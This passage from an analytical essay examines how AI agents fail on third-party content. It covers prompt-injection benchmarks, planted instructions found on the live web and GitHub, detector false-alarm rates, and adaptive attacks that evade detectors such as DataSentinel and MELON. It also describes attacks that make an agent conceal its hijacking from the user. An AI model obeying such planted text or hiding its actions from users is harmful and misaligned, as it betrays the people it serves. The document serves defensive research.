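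EASA does not specify how to demonstrate completeness. In *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) propose a method and try it on VerticalCAS, a system under development that advises pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes close. They describe an encounter with five variables and divide each into bins: 100 for relative altitude, 32 for each aircraft's vertical speed, 60 for the seconds until the closest approach and 9 for the previous advice. This gives 55,296,000 combinations.

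They then reduced this number. The other aircraft flew level in their scenarios, and the previous advice does not affect the geometry of the encounter, so they gave each of these variables a single bin. That left 192,000 combinations. Next, they removed encounters in which the aircraft were moving apart vertically and those in which they could not get close enough in time. The largest relevant difference in altitude with τ minutes to go is

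h_max(τ) = min(1,500 ft, 100 ft + 3,200 ft/min × τ)

where 100 feet is the threshold for a near collision and 3,200 feet per minute is the fastest that the aircraft can close the gap. Ten seconds before the closest approach, this is about 633 feet. Anything beyond that cannot become a near collision, so nobody has to test it. These steps left 76,416 combinations.

The team had 1.97 million rows of data from earlier work, which covered 2,001 of these combinations, or 2.62%. Stefani and colleagues expected a low figure because the earlier scenarios were not meant to cover the domain, and their method lists the missing combinations to test next. Even so, the result shows that a large test dataset can cover very little of a domain. Full coverage would not prove safety either, because a combination counts as covered once a single scenario falls within it, whether or not the system gave good advice.

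The method is hard to apply to web text. It requires variables that are continuous or have a natural order, which excludes purely categorical ones. A developer can bin pages by length or age, but there is no obvious scale for what a page means. The altitude formula also has no equivalent for text, because nothing limits how much a sentence can change an agent's next ten actions in the way that physics limits how far an aircraft can climb in ten seconds. Finally, representativeness requires a distribution, and people who write web pages can shift it as soon as they learn how the agent works.

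A typed interface avoids some of this. The interface for the filter purchase allows 300,006 observations per supplier, the same order of magnitude as the 192,000 combinations in the VerticalCAS study. A tester could cover them systematically, but only for the model that receives the typed values.

Even good bins describe only the inputs. Stefani and colleagues note that their method does not cover how the network represents inputs internally, where two similar inputs may end up far apart. Ryan and McDermid make this gap their main point. People describe a domain in terms such as fog, junctions and pedestrians, while a learned model responds to patterns in arrays of numbers, so conditions that are hard for a person are not necessarily hard for the model.

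They show a picture of street art on a building that the image-recognition model YOLOv5 labelled as a bus. Their more serious example is the automated car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. The car kept changing its classification of the woman, who was pushing a bicycle, and lost track of where she was going. A human reader would take a specification that listed pedestrians and bicycles to cover her, but the software did not consistently recognise her as either.

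Ryan and McDermid expect that tightening the written domain and adding more test cases will at best close a few more gaps, and may create false confidence. They would rather probe the model to find the domain in which it actually works, then build monitors for the gaps. Their short position paper includes no experiment, and they say they are unsure how feasible this approach is. Retraining can also change the model's real domain, so developers would have to repeat the work.

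For an agent, "product pages from approved suppliers" is also a domain described in human terms. That description may be clear to the buyer and still include pages whose wording affects the model in ways no buyer would notice.

### A sealed library and a road with painted signs

If the four tests identify what matters, they should give sensible answers in cases where control and safety do not go together. One example is an agent that can search only a sealed library of 10,000 documents. Outsiders wrote all of them, but nobody can change them, and the agent has no other tools and no memory of earlier tasks.

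Premise 2 of the simple argument is true here, since neither the developer nor the user chose the wording, yet a specification is possible. The developer can define the content by listing the documents. A program can then compare each document with the stored copies and block any that does not match. The developer can also have people read all 10,000 documents, correct or remove the bad ones, and run tests that will still apply next month. In the terms of Abadi and colleagues, the designer faces one known environment instead of every possible one.

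A sealed library can still be unsafe. A document that is harmless alone may mislead the agent when read after another, and testers cannot try every sequence, because there are about 10²⁰ of them if the agent reads five documents in a task. But testers can sample sequences and expect the results to hold, because no author is reacting to the tests. They need to repeat some of the tests each time the developer adds a document.

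Suppose rival manufacturers paint the signs on an otherwise ordinary road used by a self-driving car. A rival who wants the car to look bad could paint a lower speed limit to make it crawl, or a higher one to make it dangerous. The car's cameras may read every sign correctly and still not reveal who painted it. Tests on last month's signs are weak evidence of how the car will handle next month's, because the rivals can watch the car and repaint. If the car stops as a precaution whenever a sign looks suspicious, a rival can stop it anywhere by painting such a sign. Similarly, if a purchasing agent abandons any supplier whose page contains suspicious text, a competitor who can post a review on that page can make the agent abandon the supplier.

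So the car has the same problem as the agent once its inputs carry meaning and come from people who want it to fail. Signs on real roads are more dependable because a public authority puts them up and can replace defaced ones. Some of the purchasing agent's content may have similar backing, such as a price feed that a supplier has agreed by contract to keep accurate, but no authority enforces accuracy on the open web.

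Even without trustworthy signs, the carmaker could make some promises. It could take speed limits from a map that the rivals cannot edit, cap the car's speed in the software, and have the car brake for any obstacle its radar detects, whatever the signs show. The car might be slow and sometimes take the wrong turning, but the rivals could not make it exceed its speed cap by painting signs.

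## What third-party content does to agents, and what test results show

A developer who cannot limit what an agent reads can still measure how often the agent fails when processing that content. A domain specification might then state a maximum failure rate, such as one per thousand pages, as engineers do for brakes and bearings. Whether the rate is as reliable for an agent depends on how testers count failures and whether future pages resemble the ones they tested.

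### Content that nobody aimed at an agent

Besides being wrong or out of date, ordinary content may be irrelevant or contradictory. A search for a filter may return snippets about a part with a similar number, and two pages may disagree about which machines the filter fits. Formats can also change. If a supplier's API switches its prices from cents to euros, an agent that still divides by 100 will read a 120-euro filter as costing 1.20 euros and pick it as the cheapest. Scanning for hidden instructions would not detect any of these problems.

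Other material is designed to manipulate people rather than agents. Dark patterns are interface designs that push users into choices they did not mean to make. For example, an online shop might add a warranty to every cart and leave the customer to remove it. In 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission and consumer protection agencies in other countries found at least one possible dark pattern on nearly 76% of the websites and apps they examined.

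Ersoy, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents*, tested whether these designs also work on agents. They built a shop, a news site, a streaming service and a health portal, along with 14 dark patterns they could switch on or off. Six agents, running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4o or Gemini 2.5 Pro, then did tasks such as buying the best-reviewed water bottle. Software logged every click and keystroke and checked the log against fixed conditions, such as whether the agent had paid for the bottle and whether it had also paid for a warranty.

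With one dark pattern present, the agents fell for it 41% of the time on average. The agents best at completing tasks were also the most susceptible, possibly because an agent has to reach the checkout before it can buy an unwanted warranty, and a weak agent may get stuck earlier. Most of the agents were worse at both completing tasks and avoiding dark patterns when they could see the page as an image.

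The most effective warning prompts gave step-by-step instructions for avoiding one particular pattern, but they reduced susceptibility by only around 32% on average. To write them, the developer must know the pattern in advance.

All three models are old, so the 41% is weak evidence about current agents. Some patterns affected an agent only when another pattern was present, and this finding may hold for longer. A tester who tries each pattern separately would miss these effects, and ten patterns on one site allow 1,024 combinations.

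### How testers measure attacks

To test hostile content, testers plant the text themselves and count how often the agent follows the instructions in it. InjecAgent, an early benchmark, had 1,054 test cases. GPT-4 followed the planted instructions in 24% of them, according to Rashidi (2026), *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents*. InjecAgent always placed the text in the first tool result, so it did not test what happens when the text appears later.

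AgentDojo, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2024, tests agents under more realistic conditions. Each test combines a user task with an injected task, which is the attacker's goal. For example, the user asks what they spent in March, and a transaction record in a simulated bank contains text telling the agent to change the user's password. The agent chooses its own tool calls, and a program then checks what it did.

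The program scores separately whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it carried out the attacker's. Testers need both scores because an agent that refuses to open anything has an attack success rate of zero but is useless. *Will the User Ever Know?* (Lee, Kim and Lee, 2026) used a version with 949 pairs of tasks: 560 in office work, 144 in banking, 140 in travel and 105 in the workplace chat program Slack.

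Their own interest was in something that the attack success rate leaves out, namely whether the user could notice the attack. They call a success overt if the agent's final message reveals the attacker's task and covert if it does not, so

attack success rate = overt success rate + covert success rate

Across 2,087 successful attacks, overt and covert successes tended to differ in what the agent did after completing the attacker's task. In about 71% of the overt successes, the agent ended its run immediately, and its final message described what it had just done. In about 68% of the covert ones, it returned to the user's task and reported on that instead. Lee and colleagues then designed an attack that steers the agent back to the user's task. This raised the covert success rate by 3.79 to 12.01 percentage points over the strongest earlier attack, depending on the model.

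This weakens one safeguard for a purchasing agent, the user's ability to catch its mistakes. If the agent sends a supplier the company's price list and then orders the filter, its final message may mention only the filter.

An attack success rate can also be low because the agent never read the planted text. Rashidi ran GPT-4o-mini on 20 scenarios and moved the text from the first tool result to the fifth.

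| Position of the planted text | Agent never reached it | Agent read it and resisted | Agent followed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| First tool result | 2 | 6 | 12 |
| Second | 13 | 3 | 4 |
| Third | 13 | 5 | 2 |
| Fourth | 16 | 4 | 0 |
| Fifth | 19 | 1 | 0 |

The fall in the success rate from 60% to zero is weak evidence of growing resistance, because each scenario needed only three tool calls and the agent had usually finished before it could reach the fourth result. Rashidi gives 16.1% as the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for zero successes in 20 trials, but only four of those 20 agents read the text in the fourth result. The same formula gives 49% for zero successes in four trials.

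### Attack success rates of current models

Developers publish some of these rates in system cards, the safety documents that accompany a new model. Anthropic reports in its card for Claude Opus 5 that the model's largest gains in agentic safety over Opus 4.8 were in resistance to prompt injection. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, no attack succeeded in any of 129 browser scenarios.

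Anthropic also uses a benchmark it developed with the security company Gray Swan and two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to TechFeed, it has 28 scenarios in coding, tool use and operating graphical interfaces, with 1,130 attack patterns. It replaced an older Gray Swan benchmark on which Claude models had nearly reached the best possible score. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results for that earlier model in a Gray Swan test with up to 100 attempts.

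| Model and test | Attempts allowed | Share of cases in which an attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, earlier Gray Swan test | 1 | 4.7% |
| | 10 | 33.6% |
| | 100 | 63% |
| Opus 4.8, newer benchmark | 1 | 0.5% |
| | 15 | 5.5% |
| Opus 5, newer benchmark | 1 | 0.2% |
| | 15 | 2.0% |

Opus 5 improved on Opus 4.8, and the comparison is fair because both models took the same test. The 2.0% and 63% rates are not comparable because they come from different tests with different numbers of attempts. A rate means little without the number of attempts, as the three rows for Opus 4.5 show.

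Attack success rates also depend on the unit being counted. In late 2025, Anthropic tested its browser agent with an adaptive attacker, a program that got 100 attempts in each test environment. The attacks succeeded 8.0% of the time against Opus 4.5 alone and 1.4% of the time with improved safeguards. These are shares of all individual attacks, so a user can't tell from them how many environments the attacker broke into. The 1.4% rate could mean that it eventually broke into most environments once, or that it broke into a few of them many times.

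Comparing companies is harder still. VentureBeat listed what each had published by spring 2026. Anthropic gave results for tool use, coding, computer use and browsing, at several different numbers of attempts. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 had a single score for connectors, which link the model to outside services, from a test that used known attacks. Google had published no injection results for its Gemini 3 models. Meta, which releases open models, relied on AgentDojo.

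Relying on known attacks seriously limits an evaluation. CAISI ran its own experiments on hijacking agents, and its parent agency, NIST, lists the need for adaptive evaluations as one of the lessons, because a system that resists familiar attacks may still fall to new ones. *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (Salbego, 2026) also uses an adaptive approach in its study of 14 models.

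Public competitions are adaptive almost by nature, because contestants see what fails and try something else. Gray Swan ran one with the two government institutes and developers including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Contestants had to hijack an agent and hide this from its user. They made more than 272,000 attempts and succeeded at least once against every model. The security company PromptArmor likewise claims in *FrontierBreach* that its attacks on long business tasks succeeded against leading models from every provider. Security vendors have a reason to publish high attack success rates and model developers have a reason to publish low ones, so neither's figures should be relied on alone.

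### What people have planted on the live web

These tests measure what happens once an agent encounters an attack. The risk to a user also depends on how often agents encounter attacks, and several groups have searched the web to find out.

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang et al., 2026) describes a search of 1.2 billion addresses from an October 2025 web archive for 3,963 suspicious phrases. After checking the matches, the researchers found 12,075 instructions aimed at AI systems on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages in a million. If the purchasing agent opened three random pages per task, it would encounter such text in roughly one task out of 40,000.

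Much of this text has little to do with theft. Across all of Khodayari and colleagues' data, including two smaller sources, about 4,000 of the instructions were meant to protect a site's content, 3,000 to expose automated visitors, and 1,500 to improve someone's reputation. Fifty-four templates accounted for 95% of the cases. The researchers also replayed pages to 13 models in 5,200 trials, asking for a summary each time. Smaller models complied up to 8% of the time when they received plain text. When the page kept its structure, compliance was between 0.2% and 1.1%.

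Google searched several monthly snapshots of the same archive, each with two to three billion pages, and found mostly pranks, advice to AI readers and attempts to promote a business. It also found crude instructions to steal data or delete files. The number of malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026) reports that the security company Forcepoint found attempts at fraud that were more deliberate. One page contained complete details of a PayPal payment for any agent able to make one.

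On GitHub, where programmers share and discuss code, anyone with an account can write text that a project's own agents will read. Nakibly and Babo (2026), in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, searched 142.7 million posts there for text that the site does not display. They confirmed 2,281 cases of hidden text for AI systems, of which 43 were attacks, or about one in 3.3 million posts. Two thirds of the cases were notes that projects had left for their own agents. These notes also account for much of the recent growth in cases, so a rise in hidden instructions does not by itself mean that attacks are increasing.

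More than half of the 43 attacks targeted the agents that projects use to sort reports, review code or run automatic checks. One in five named the targeted agent's real tools or output fields, so the attacker had evidently read how the project had set it up. One ordinary-looking bug report contained invisible text intended to make the agent that looks for duplicate reports expose the project's access token. When Nakibly and Babo replayed the attacks to five models, one small, fast model carried out 19% of them. After the researchers removed the hidden comments, no model carried out any of the attacks.

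Attackers can also draw agents to their own pages. Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes two campaigns that the security company had found by July 2026. One used a fake software documentation site. The attackers filled the page with search terms so that it would rank highly when programmers or agents looked for help with installation problems. Invisible text and metadata presented a three-dollar licence as the routine way to fix an error, and gave ways to pay by card or cryptocurrency.

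Zscaler sent a test agent to the site with a payment tool, no spending limit and no real money. The agent paid when run on four of 26 models: two versions of Llama, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The attacker's cryptocurrency wallet had received payments, but they were for larger amounts, and Zscaler thinks they may have come from earlier schemes, so there is no proof that anyone's agent lost money to this site.

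The other campaign imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and told AI readers to treat the copy as the original. Two of the 26 models accepted the copy in at least one test. GPT-5.4 did so when the context included other web sources but not the official address, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so when it saw only the fake page. No model was fooled when Zscaler also supplied the real site, so the page's effect depended on what else was in the context.

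Given these campaigns, the prevalence figures may understate agents' exposure to such pages. Eight pages in a million is an average over an archive, and agents do not open pages at random. Nearly every agent that searches for a particular error message will encounter the page that ranks first for it. The scans also looked for familiar phrases, and a page that describes a payment as a normal step may contain none of them.

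### What 3,000 trials without a failure support

Suppose the developer of the purchasing agent tests it on 3,000 pages and it handles every one correctly. If each page has the same chance p of causing a failure and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failure is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.001

A higher failure rate would have produced at least one failure in more than 95% of such tests. For n trials without a failure the bound is about 3/n, which is easy to remember. A rate of 0.1% per item sounds small, but the agent reads 16 items for each purchase, so the chance of at least one failure in a task is

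1 − 0.999¹⁶ ≈ 1.6%

After 100 purchases the agent has read 1,600 items, and the chance of at least one failure is

1 − 0.999¹⁶⁰⁰ ≈ 80%

The test cannot rule out an 80% chance that the agent will fail at least once in 100 purchases. This upper bound doesn't mean that the agent will probably fail, since the true failure rate per trial may be far below 0.1%, or zero. To bring the bound down to 1%, the developer would need about 477,000 trials without a failure.

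No attack on Opus 5 in the browser succeeded in 129 scenarios. The same calculation gives an upper bound of 2.3% on the chance of a successful attack per scenario, assuming the scenarios are a random sample of those that users will face. That assumption is very unlikely to be true, since nobody has a list of future scenarios to sample from.

### Trials that are not independent

The tests in most benchmarks are not independent because they share material. The 949 pairs in AgentDojo reuse 97 user tasks. If an agent passed all 949, treating the pairs as independent would give a bound of 0.3%. If pairs with the same user task always had the same result, there would in effect be only 97 trials, and the bound would be 3%. The correct bound is somewhere between the two, but the number of passes is not enough to determine it. Pages sampled from the live web are not independent either, because 54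 templates account for nearly all the planted instructions that Khodayari and colleagues found.

The results for Opus 4.5 are direct evidence that repeated attempts are not independent. At a 4.7% success rate per attempt, 100 independent attempts would succeed at least once in 99% of cases, but the measured figure was 63%. Apparently, nearly all attempts fail in some cases, while in others one succeeds quickly.

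The purchasing agent's 1.6% chance of failure per task hardly depends on the assumption that failures are independent, because the chance of at least one failure among 16 items can never exceed the sum of the 16 separate chances. The 80% figure does depend on it, because if failures have a common cause, most sets of 100 purchases may have none and a few may have many. The supplier's switch from cents to euros, for example, would cause no failures until the day of the change, and then one at every query to that supplier. An average rate doesn't show this clustering, but a company would plan quite differently for one wrong filter a month than for 40 in a single afternoon.

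### Authors who adapt

A larger difficulty is that the bound applies only to the distribution of content in the test. Let F(x) be the chance that the agent fails after reading text x, and let Q(x) be the chance that x comes up in the test. The test estimates the average

p = Σ Q(x) F(x)

with the sum taken over all texts. When ordinary authors write the pages, Q may drift slowly, and the developer can repeat the test every month. An attacker has no reason to draw from Q at all. They look for a text for which F(x) is high and put it where agents will read it.

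An agent with an average failure rate of 0.1% may handle 999 texts in a thousand perfectly and always fail on the remaining one. Once an attacker finds such a text, the agent will fail every time it opens the attacker's page, although neither the agent nor its test score has changed. The 3,000 clean trials are evidence that a randomly picked text is unlikely to cause a failure, but they put no limit on the highest value of F(x).

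Attackers can do much better than that, because they can often rehearse against the same commercial model before they publish anything, and they lose little when an attempt fails. The rise from 4.7% to 63% over 100 attempts gives some idea of how much persistence helps. It also suggests why single-attempt rates are the wrong ones to quote for an open web page, whose author can revise it as often as they like. The authors on GitHub who named an agent's real tools had already done some preparation by reading about their target.

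Developers could point to the crawls as evidence that most web authors are not attackers. This is a good reason to expect few failures at present, but a weaker basis for a safety claim, because the number of attacks depends partly on how much there is to gain. Google expects attacks to grow in number and sophistication as agents become more capable and attackers automate their work. If agents start to handle most of a company's purchases, last year's low prevalence would be poor evidence of how common attacks will be next year.

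### What measured rates can still do

Giving two versions of an agent the same test can still show which one handles it better, even if neither score predicts the failure rate in use. The fall from 5.5% to 2.0% between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 is a useful comparison of this kind, as is the drop from 8.0% to 1.4% when Anthropic added safeguards to its browser agent. Rerunning a stored set of old attacks also detects regressions, in which an update brings back a weakness that the developer had fixed.

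Small changes in a low failure rate are hard to detect. If the true rate doubled from 0.1% to 0.2%, a test with 3,000 independent trials would produce six failures on average instead of three. But an unchanged agent would produce six or more in about 8% of tests, so the developer could not be sure that the rate had changed. A benchmark also becomes less useful for comparing good systems when they all score near zero, which is why Anthropic replaced its older one.

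Model rankings also depend on the kind of attack. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) reports a comparison of 15 closed models under single prompts and under conversations in which the attacker keeps trying. The attack success rate for Gemini 3 Pro rose from about 18% with single prompts to 73% in conversations. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite had a relatively high rate with single prompts but the lowest of all the models in conversations, at about 8%. The user typed these attacks, so the rates do not carry over to attacks in web pages, but rankings probably vary with the kind of attack there too.

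Settings can matter as much as the choice of model. The rate for Grok 4.1 Fast in conversations was 88% with its reasoning mode off and roughly half that with it on. A developer who puts a measured rate into a domain specification would therefore have to name the model version, settings, safeguards, set of attacks and number of attempts, and measure again when any of them changes. With these details, the rate is a sound condition for releasing an update, but they don't cover the supplier's pages, which the developer can't keep from changing.

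## Defining acceptable content by what the text says

A developer who cannot promise a failure rate for a supplier's pages could instead set a condition on what the pages say. A program would discard unacceptable texts, and the developer's safety claims would cover only the rest. This works only if the developer can define "acceptable" and the program can recognise acceptable text before the model acts on it.

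### One sentence in two tasks

A supplier's page about faulty parts might contain the sentence "send the form to this address". A purchasing agent should send the form if the user asked it to return a filter by following the page's instructions, but it should send nothing if the user asked only for a summary. A test based only on the text gives the same result in both cases, so it must be wrong in one of them.

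It helps to judge the text against the task as well. *AlignSentinel* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sorts inputs by how they relate to the higher-priority instruction that sets the task. A misaligned instruction attempts to override the task, an aligned instruction is consistent with it, and a non-instruction input neither reinforces nor contradicts it. In the paper's example, a writing assistant calls a grammar checker, which returns advice such as simplifying complex sentences. The advice is phrased as a command, but the assistant should follow it because it is consistent with the task.

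But a stranger might post a comment under the returns instructions with a different address. Both addresses fit the user's request to follow the page, yet only the supplier is entitled to tell customers where to send their forms. Acceptability is therefore a relation between three things:

Acceptable(x, t, a)

Here x is the text, t the task, and a the authority that the user or developer has given to the text's author.

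Several model developers publish rules that rank sources by authority. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, summarise these rules in a table with the model trainer's own rules at the top and tool outputs, retrieved documents and web pages at the bottom, where they have no authority by default. A supplier's instructions and a stranger's comment on the same web page therefore both rank at the bottom. To separate them, the program would have to know who wrote each one, which it cannot tell from the wording.

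How a retrieved sentence relates to the user's request can also change during a session. If the user reads the summary and then tells the agent to follow the page, the agent should now act on a sentence in its context that it should have ignored before. A label that the program attached when the page arrived would then be wrong.

Under Jia and colleagues' definitions, a page that falsely lists a 120-euro filter at 12 euros is a non-instruction input, as is an accurate price list. A definition of acceptable text that excluded false prices would have to refer to the actual prices, which are not in the text.

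### Recognise first, then process

Language-theoretic security, an approach to computer security, requires programmers to define a program's valid inputs as a formal language and write a recogniser that accepts or rejects every possible string. The rest of the program may process only what the recogniser has accepted. The rule is meant to stop programs from acting on input they have only partly checked. It also favours simple input languages, because for some complex ones no program can decide whether any given string belongs.

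A price field suits this rule well because the developer can define a valid price as one to three digits, a decimal point and two more digits. A recogniser reads the input once from left to right, accepts exactly 111,000 strings and rejects everything else, including any sentence. It accepts "12.00" even if the real price is different, but it prevents anyone from putting an instruction in the field.

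If the developer defines the language of acceptable free text as "any text", the recogniser accepts everything. The developer wants to define it as the texts that will not make the agent do something its user would object to, but whether a text qualifies depends on how a large language model will respond to it in a particular task. The recogniser would therefore have to predict the model's behaviour.

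In principle, a developer could test whether a text is safe by running an isolated copy of the agent on it and observing what the copy does. But a model would then have to process the text before anyone knew whether it was safe to process. The agent may still behave differently from the copy, because the model samples its output and the harm may depend on pages that the agent has not yet opened. A developer could also accept only pages written in a small, controlled subset of English with a formal grammar, but few suppliers write such pages.

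### How detectors work

Detectors estimate whether a text contains an attack, but they do not achieve full recognition. The simplest ones search for known phrases. David C warns against relying on such lists because an attacker can rephrase an instruction in endless ways. Corll (2026), in *The Mirror Design Pattern*, tested 75 hand-written patterns on 524 texts. When a pattern matched, the text was an attack 99.2% of the time, but the patterns found only 14.1% of the attacks. A small classifier trained on short runs of characters in 5,000 examples found 96% of the attacks but wrongly flagged 31 of 276 harmless texts.

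Liu, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *DataSentinel*, build on a method called known-answer detection, which uses a language model's weakness as a sensor. The program picks a random key k and instructs a separate detection model G to repeat k while ignoring the text that follows. It then appends the text x:

D(x) = clean if G repeats k, and contaminated otherwise

If G fails to repeat the key, the program flags x as containing something that diverted G. This is, in effect, a small version of running the text on a sealed copy.

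An ordinary model sometimes repeats the key even when x contains an attack, so Liu and colleagues train G to be easier to divert. They alternate between searching for planted texts that divert the main model while G still repeats the key, and adjusting G so that it no longer repeats the key for those texts but still does for clean ones. In their tests, G raised almost no false alarms and missed at most 7% of attacks.

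Liu and colleagues also found that the method works less well when the attacker's task is the same as the user's. This is a serious gap for a purchasing agent, because the user and a dishonest seller both want it to choose a filter, and the seller only needs to change which one it chooses.

AlignSentinel also takes the user's request into account. When a language model processes text, it computes attention weights, which determine how much each token draws on every earlier one. AlignSentinel's classifier uses the weights between the tokens of a tool result and those of the request to pick one of the three categories. Jia and colleagues report that AlignSentinel clearly outperforms detectors that flag any instruction. However, GPT-4o generated the test cases, so the scores partly measure agreement with GPT-4o on which instructions fit a task.

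### False alarms

Web pages contain many harmless instructions, such as button labels and help text. Security articles also quote attacks, and a detector has to distinguish these quotations from real attacks. Corll tested his classifier on 2,386 documents of this kind, and it flagged 51.9% of them, or 12.3% with a stricter threshold. Meta's Prompt Guard 2 detector flagged 21.3%.

Detectors also do worse on unfamiliar material. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Can Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks Be Detected and Removed?* that their detectors rarely flagged clean documents from the collection they were trained on, but did flag clean documents from other sources.

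In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested current models on pairs of web pages that differ only in whether they contain an injection, so a detector cannot score well just by learning which topics attackers prefer. Most of the injections came from real websites. The table gives results for HTML pages. The shares of attacks detected are calculated from the published accuracy and false-alarm rates, given that half the pages contain an injection.

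| Detector | Attacks found | Clean pages flagged |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe-Guard, trained on similar pairs | 98% | 1.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 21.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 97% | 14.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 80% | 4.0% |

The two GPT models found nearly all the attacks but flagged many clean pages, while Opus 5.5 flagged few clean pages but missed many attacks. BrowseSafe-Guard did best on both measures, but it had been trained on pages from the same collection, and its false-alarm rate rose to 7.4% when it read the pages as Markdown. Some models recognised an injection when asked to look for one but followed it while carrying out a task.

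The researchers labeled these pages by asking three language models to judge twice whether each page contained an injection, and kept a page if at least four of the six votes were yes. This is a reasonable way to build a benchmark, but it means that a majority vote among models determines which text is acceptable.

### One hostile page in 10,000

Because nearly all pages are harmless, a detector with a false-alarm rate of only 1% can still flag far more harmless pages than hostile ones. Suppose one page in 10,000 is hostile, and a detector flags 95% of hostile pages and 1% of harmless ones. In a million pages, it would flag about 95 hostile pages and 10,000 harmless ones.

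| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Harmless | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,094 | 989,906 | 1,000,000 |

Fewer than one alarm in a hundred is genuine. In general, if q is the share of hostile pages, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, the genuine share of alarms is

qd / (qd + (1 − q)f)

Half the alarms would be genuine only if f fell to about one in 10,500 harmless pages. The lowest rate in the table of detectors is about 140 times as high. Khodayari and colleagues found planted instructions on about eight pages in a million, and at that prevalence fewer than one alarm in a thousand would be genuine.

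For example, *BrowseSafe++* started with about 603,000 pages that a working browser agent's classifier had flagged, and added others that matched suspicious patterns. After duplicates were removed, the six-vote check confirmed an injection on 58,036 pages. Even if the classifier had flagged all of these, at most about 11% of its alarms were correct by that standard.

With a false-alarm rate of 1% per item and 16 items per purchase, about 15% of the purchasing agent's purchases would include at least one false alarm if false alarms were independent. If the agent stops each time, the user will probably start approving the alarms without reading them. If it silently drops the flagged page, it may lose the cheapest supplier.

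A second detector could recheck the pages the first one flags. If it had the same error rates and its errors were independent of the first detector's, about 90 correctly flagged pages and 100 false alarms would remain, which is much more manageable. But it would miss about five hostile pages that the first detector caught, and detectors trained on similar examples are unlikely to make independent errors.

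Comparing detectors therefore matters most at low false-alarm rates. Akinrele and Gowda (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, compared several kinds of detector with this in mind and found that none was best in every setting. So a detector's score on one collection of texts is weak evidence of how it will perform on the pages a particular agent reads.

### Attackers who know the detector

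The calculation assumes that the detector keeps finding 95% of hostile pages, but attackers can look for wording that it misses. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested this on 12 published defences, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero. Their automated attacker tried a text, observed the result and revised the text for the next attempt. They also ran a competition with more than 500 human participants.

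Four of the defences were detectors that screen text for a separate model. The attacker got past Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard and Google's Model Armor in more than 90% of cases, and past PIGuard in 71%. Many of the successful texts looked like ordinary business notes, so a detector that flagged them would also have flagged many more harmless texts. Combining several detectors did not stop the attacks either.

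Nasr and colleagues defeated DataSentinel in every case, even though its training had included adaptive attacks. Their texts redefined the task instead of openly replacing it, and the main model then did the attacker's task about as accurately as it would have without any defence.

MELON, another of the 12, runs the agent a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's and looks for tool calls that occur in both runs. The idea is that a call that does not depend on the user's request must come from the content. Attacks succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker did not know about this method, and 95% of the time when the attacker knew about it and could make the text have a different effect in each run.

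These attackers had strong advantages. The automated one saw each detector's verdict and confidence score after every attempt, which someone attacking through a web page normally would not. But anyone can download an open detector and practise on it. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful for blocking unsophisticated attacks, which probably make up most attacks on the web today.

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports a similar gap. On a small Qwen model, the average success rate of the best attack on each defence rose from 21.7% with fixed attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones. PIGuard and MELON were among the defences that had looked strongest against fixed attacks. The paper attributes the gap partly to defences that judge each observation by itself, without checking it against the user's task. A test that takes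 only the text as input has the same weakness.

In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), even the most robust model resisted only 66% of attacks at the attacker's full budget. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes more than 20,000 adaptive attacks on nine configurations that were meant to keep secrets. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. Only a check on the model's output, written in ordinary code, prevented every leak. Checking output for secrets is easier than judging a web page, because the developer knows in advance which secrets must not appear.

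### The inseparability theorem

Attackers have beaten many detectors, but that leaves open whether they can beat every possible one. In *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026) claim a mathematical limit for a broad class of models. These models use the same function, known as a shared embedding, to turn trusted and untrusted tokens into vectors, and then process all of them together.

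Let s be the trusted instructions and x the untrusted text. Let C(s ⊕ x) be the probabilities that the model assigns to its control decisions, such as whether to refuse, call a tool or write to memory. Pant and colleagues also need a relation x ≡ x′, meaning that two texts have the same content for the task. The model has what they call semantic-faithful control if, for all s, x and x′,

x ≡ x′ ⇒ C(s ⊕ x) = C(s ⊕ x′)

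The content of a text is allowed to influence the model's control decisions, but its encoding is not. For example, replacing some letters with look-alikes from another alphabet should not change whether the agent sends an email.

Their argument begins with provenance. Suppose a detector inside the model sees an internal representation and has to guess whether it came from trusted or untrusted text, with both equally likely. The lowest possible error rate is

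P = ½ (1 − TV)

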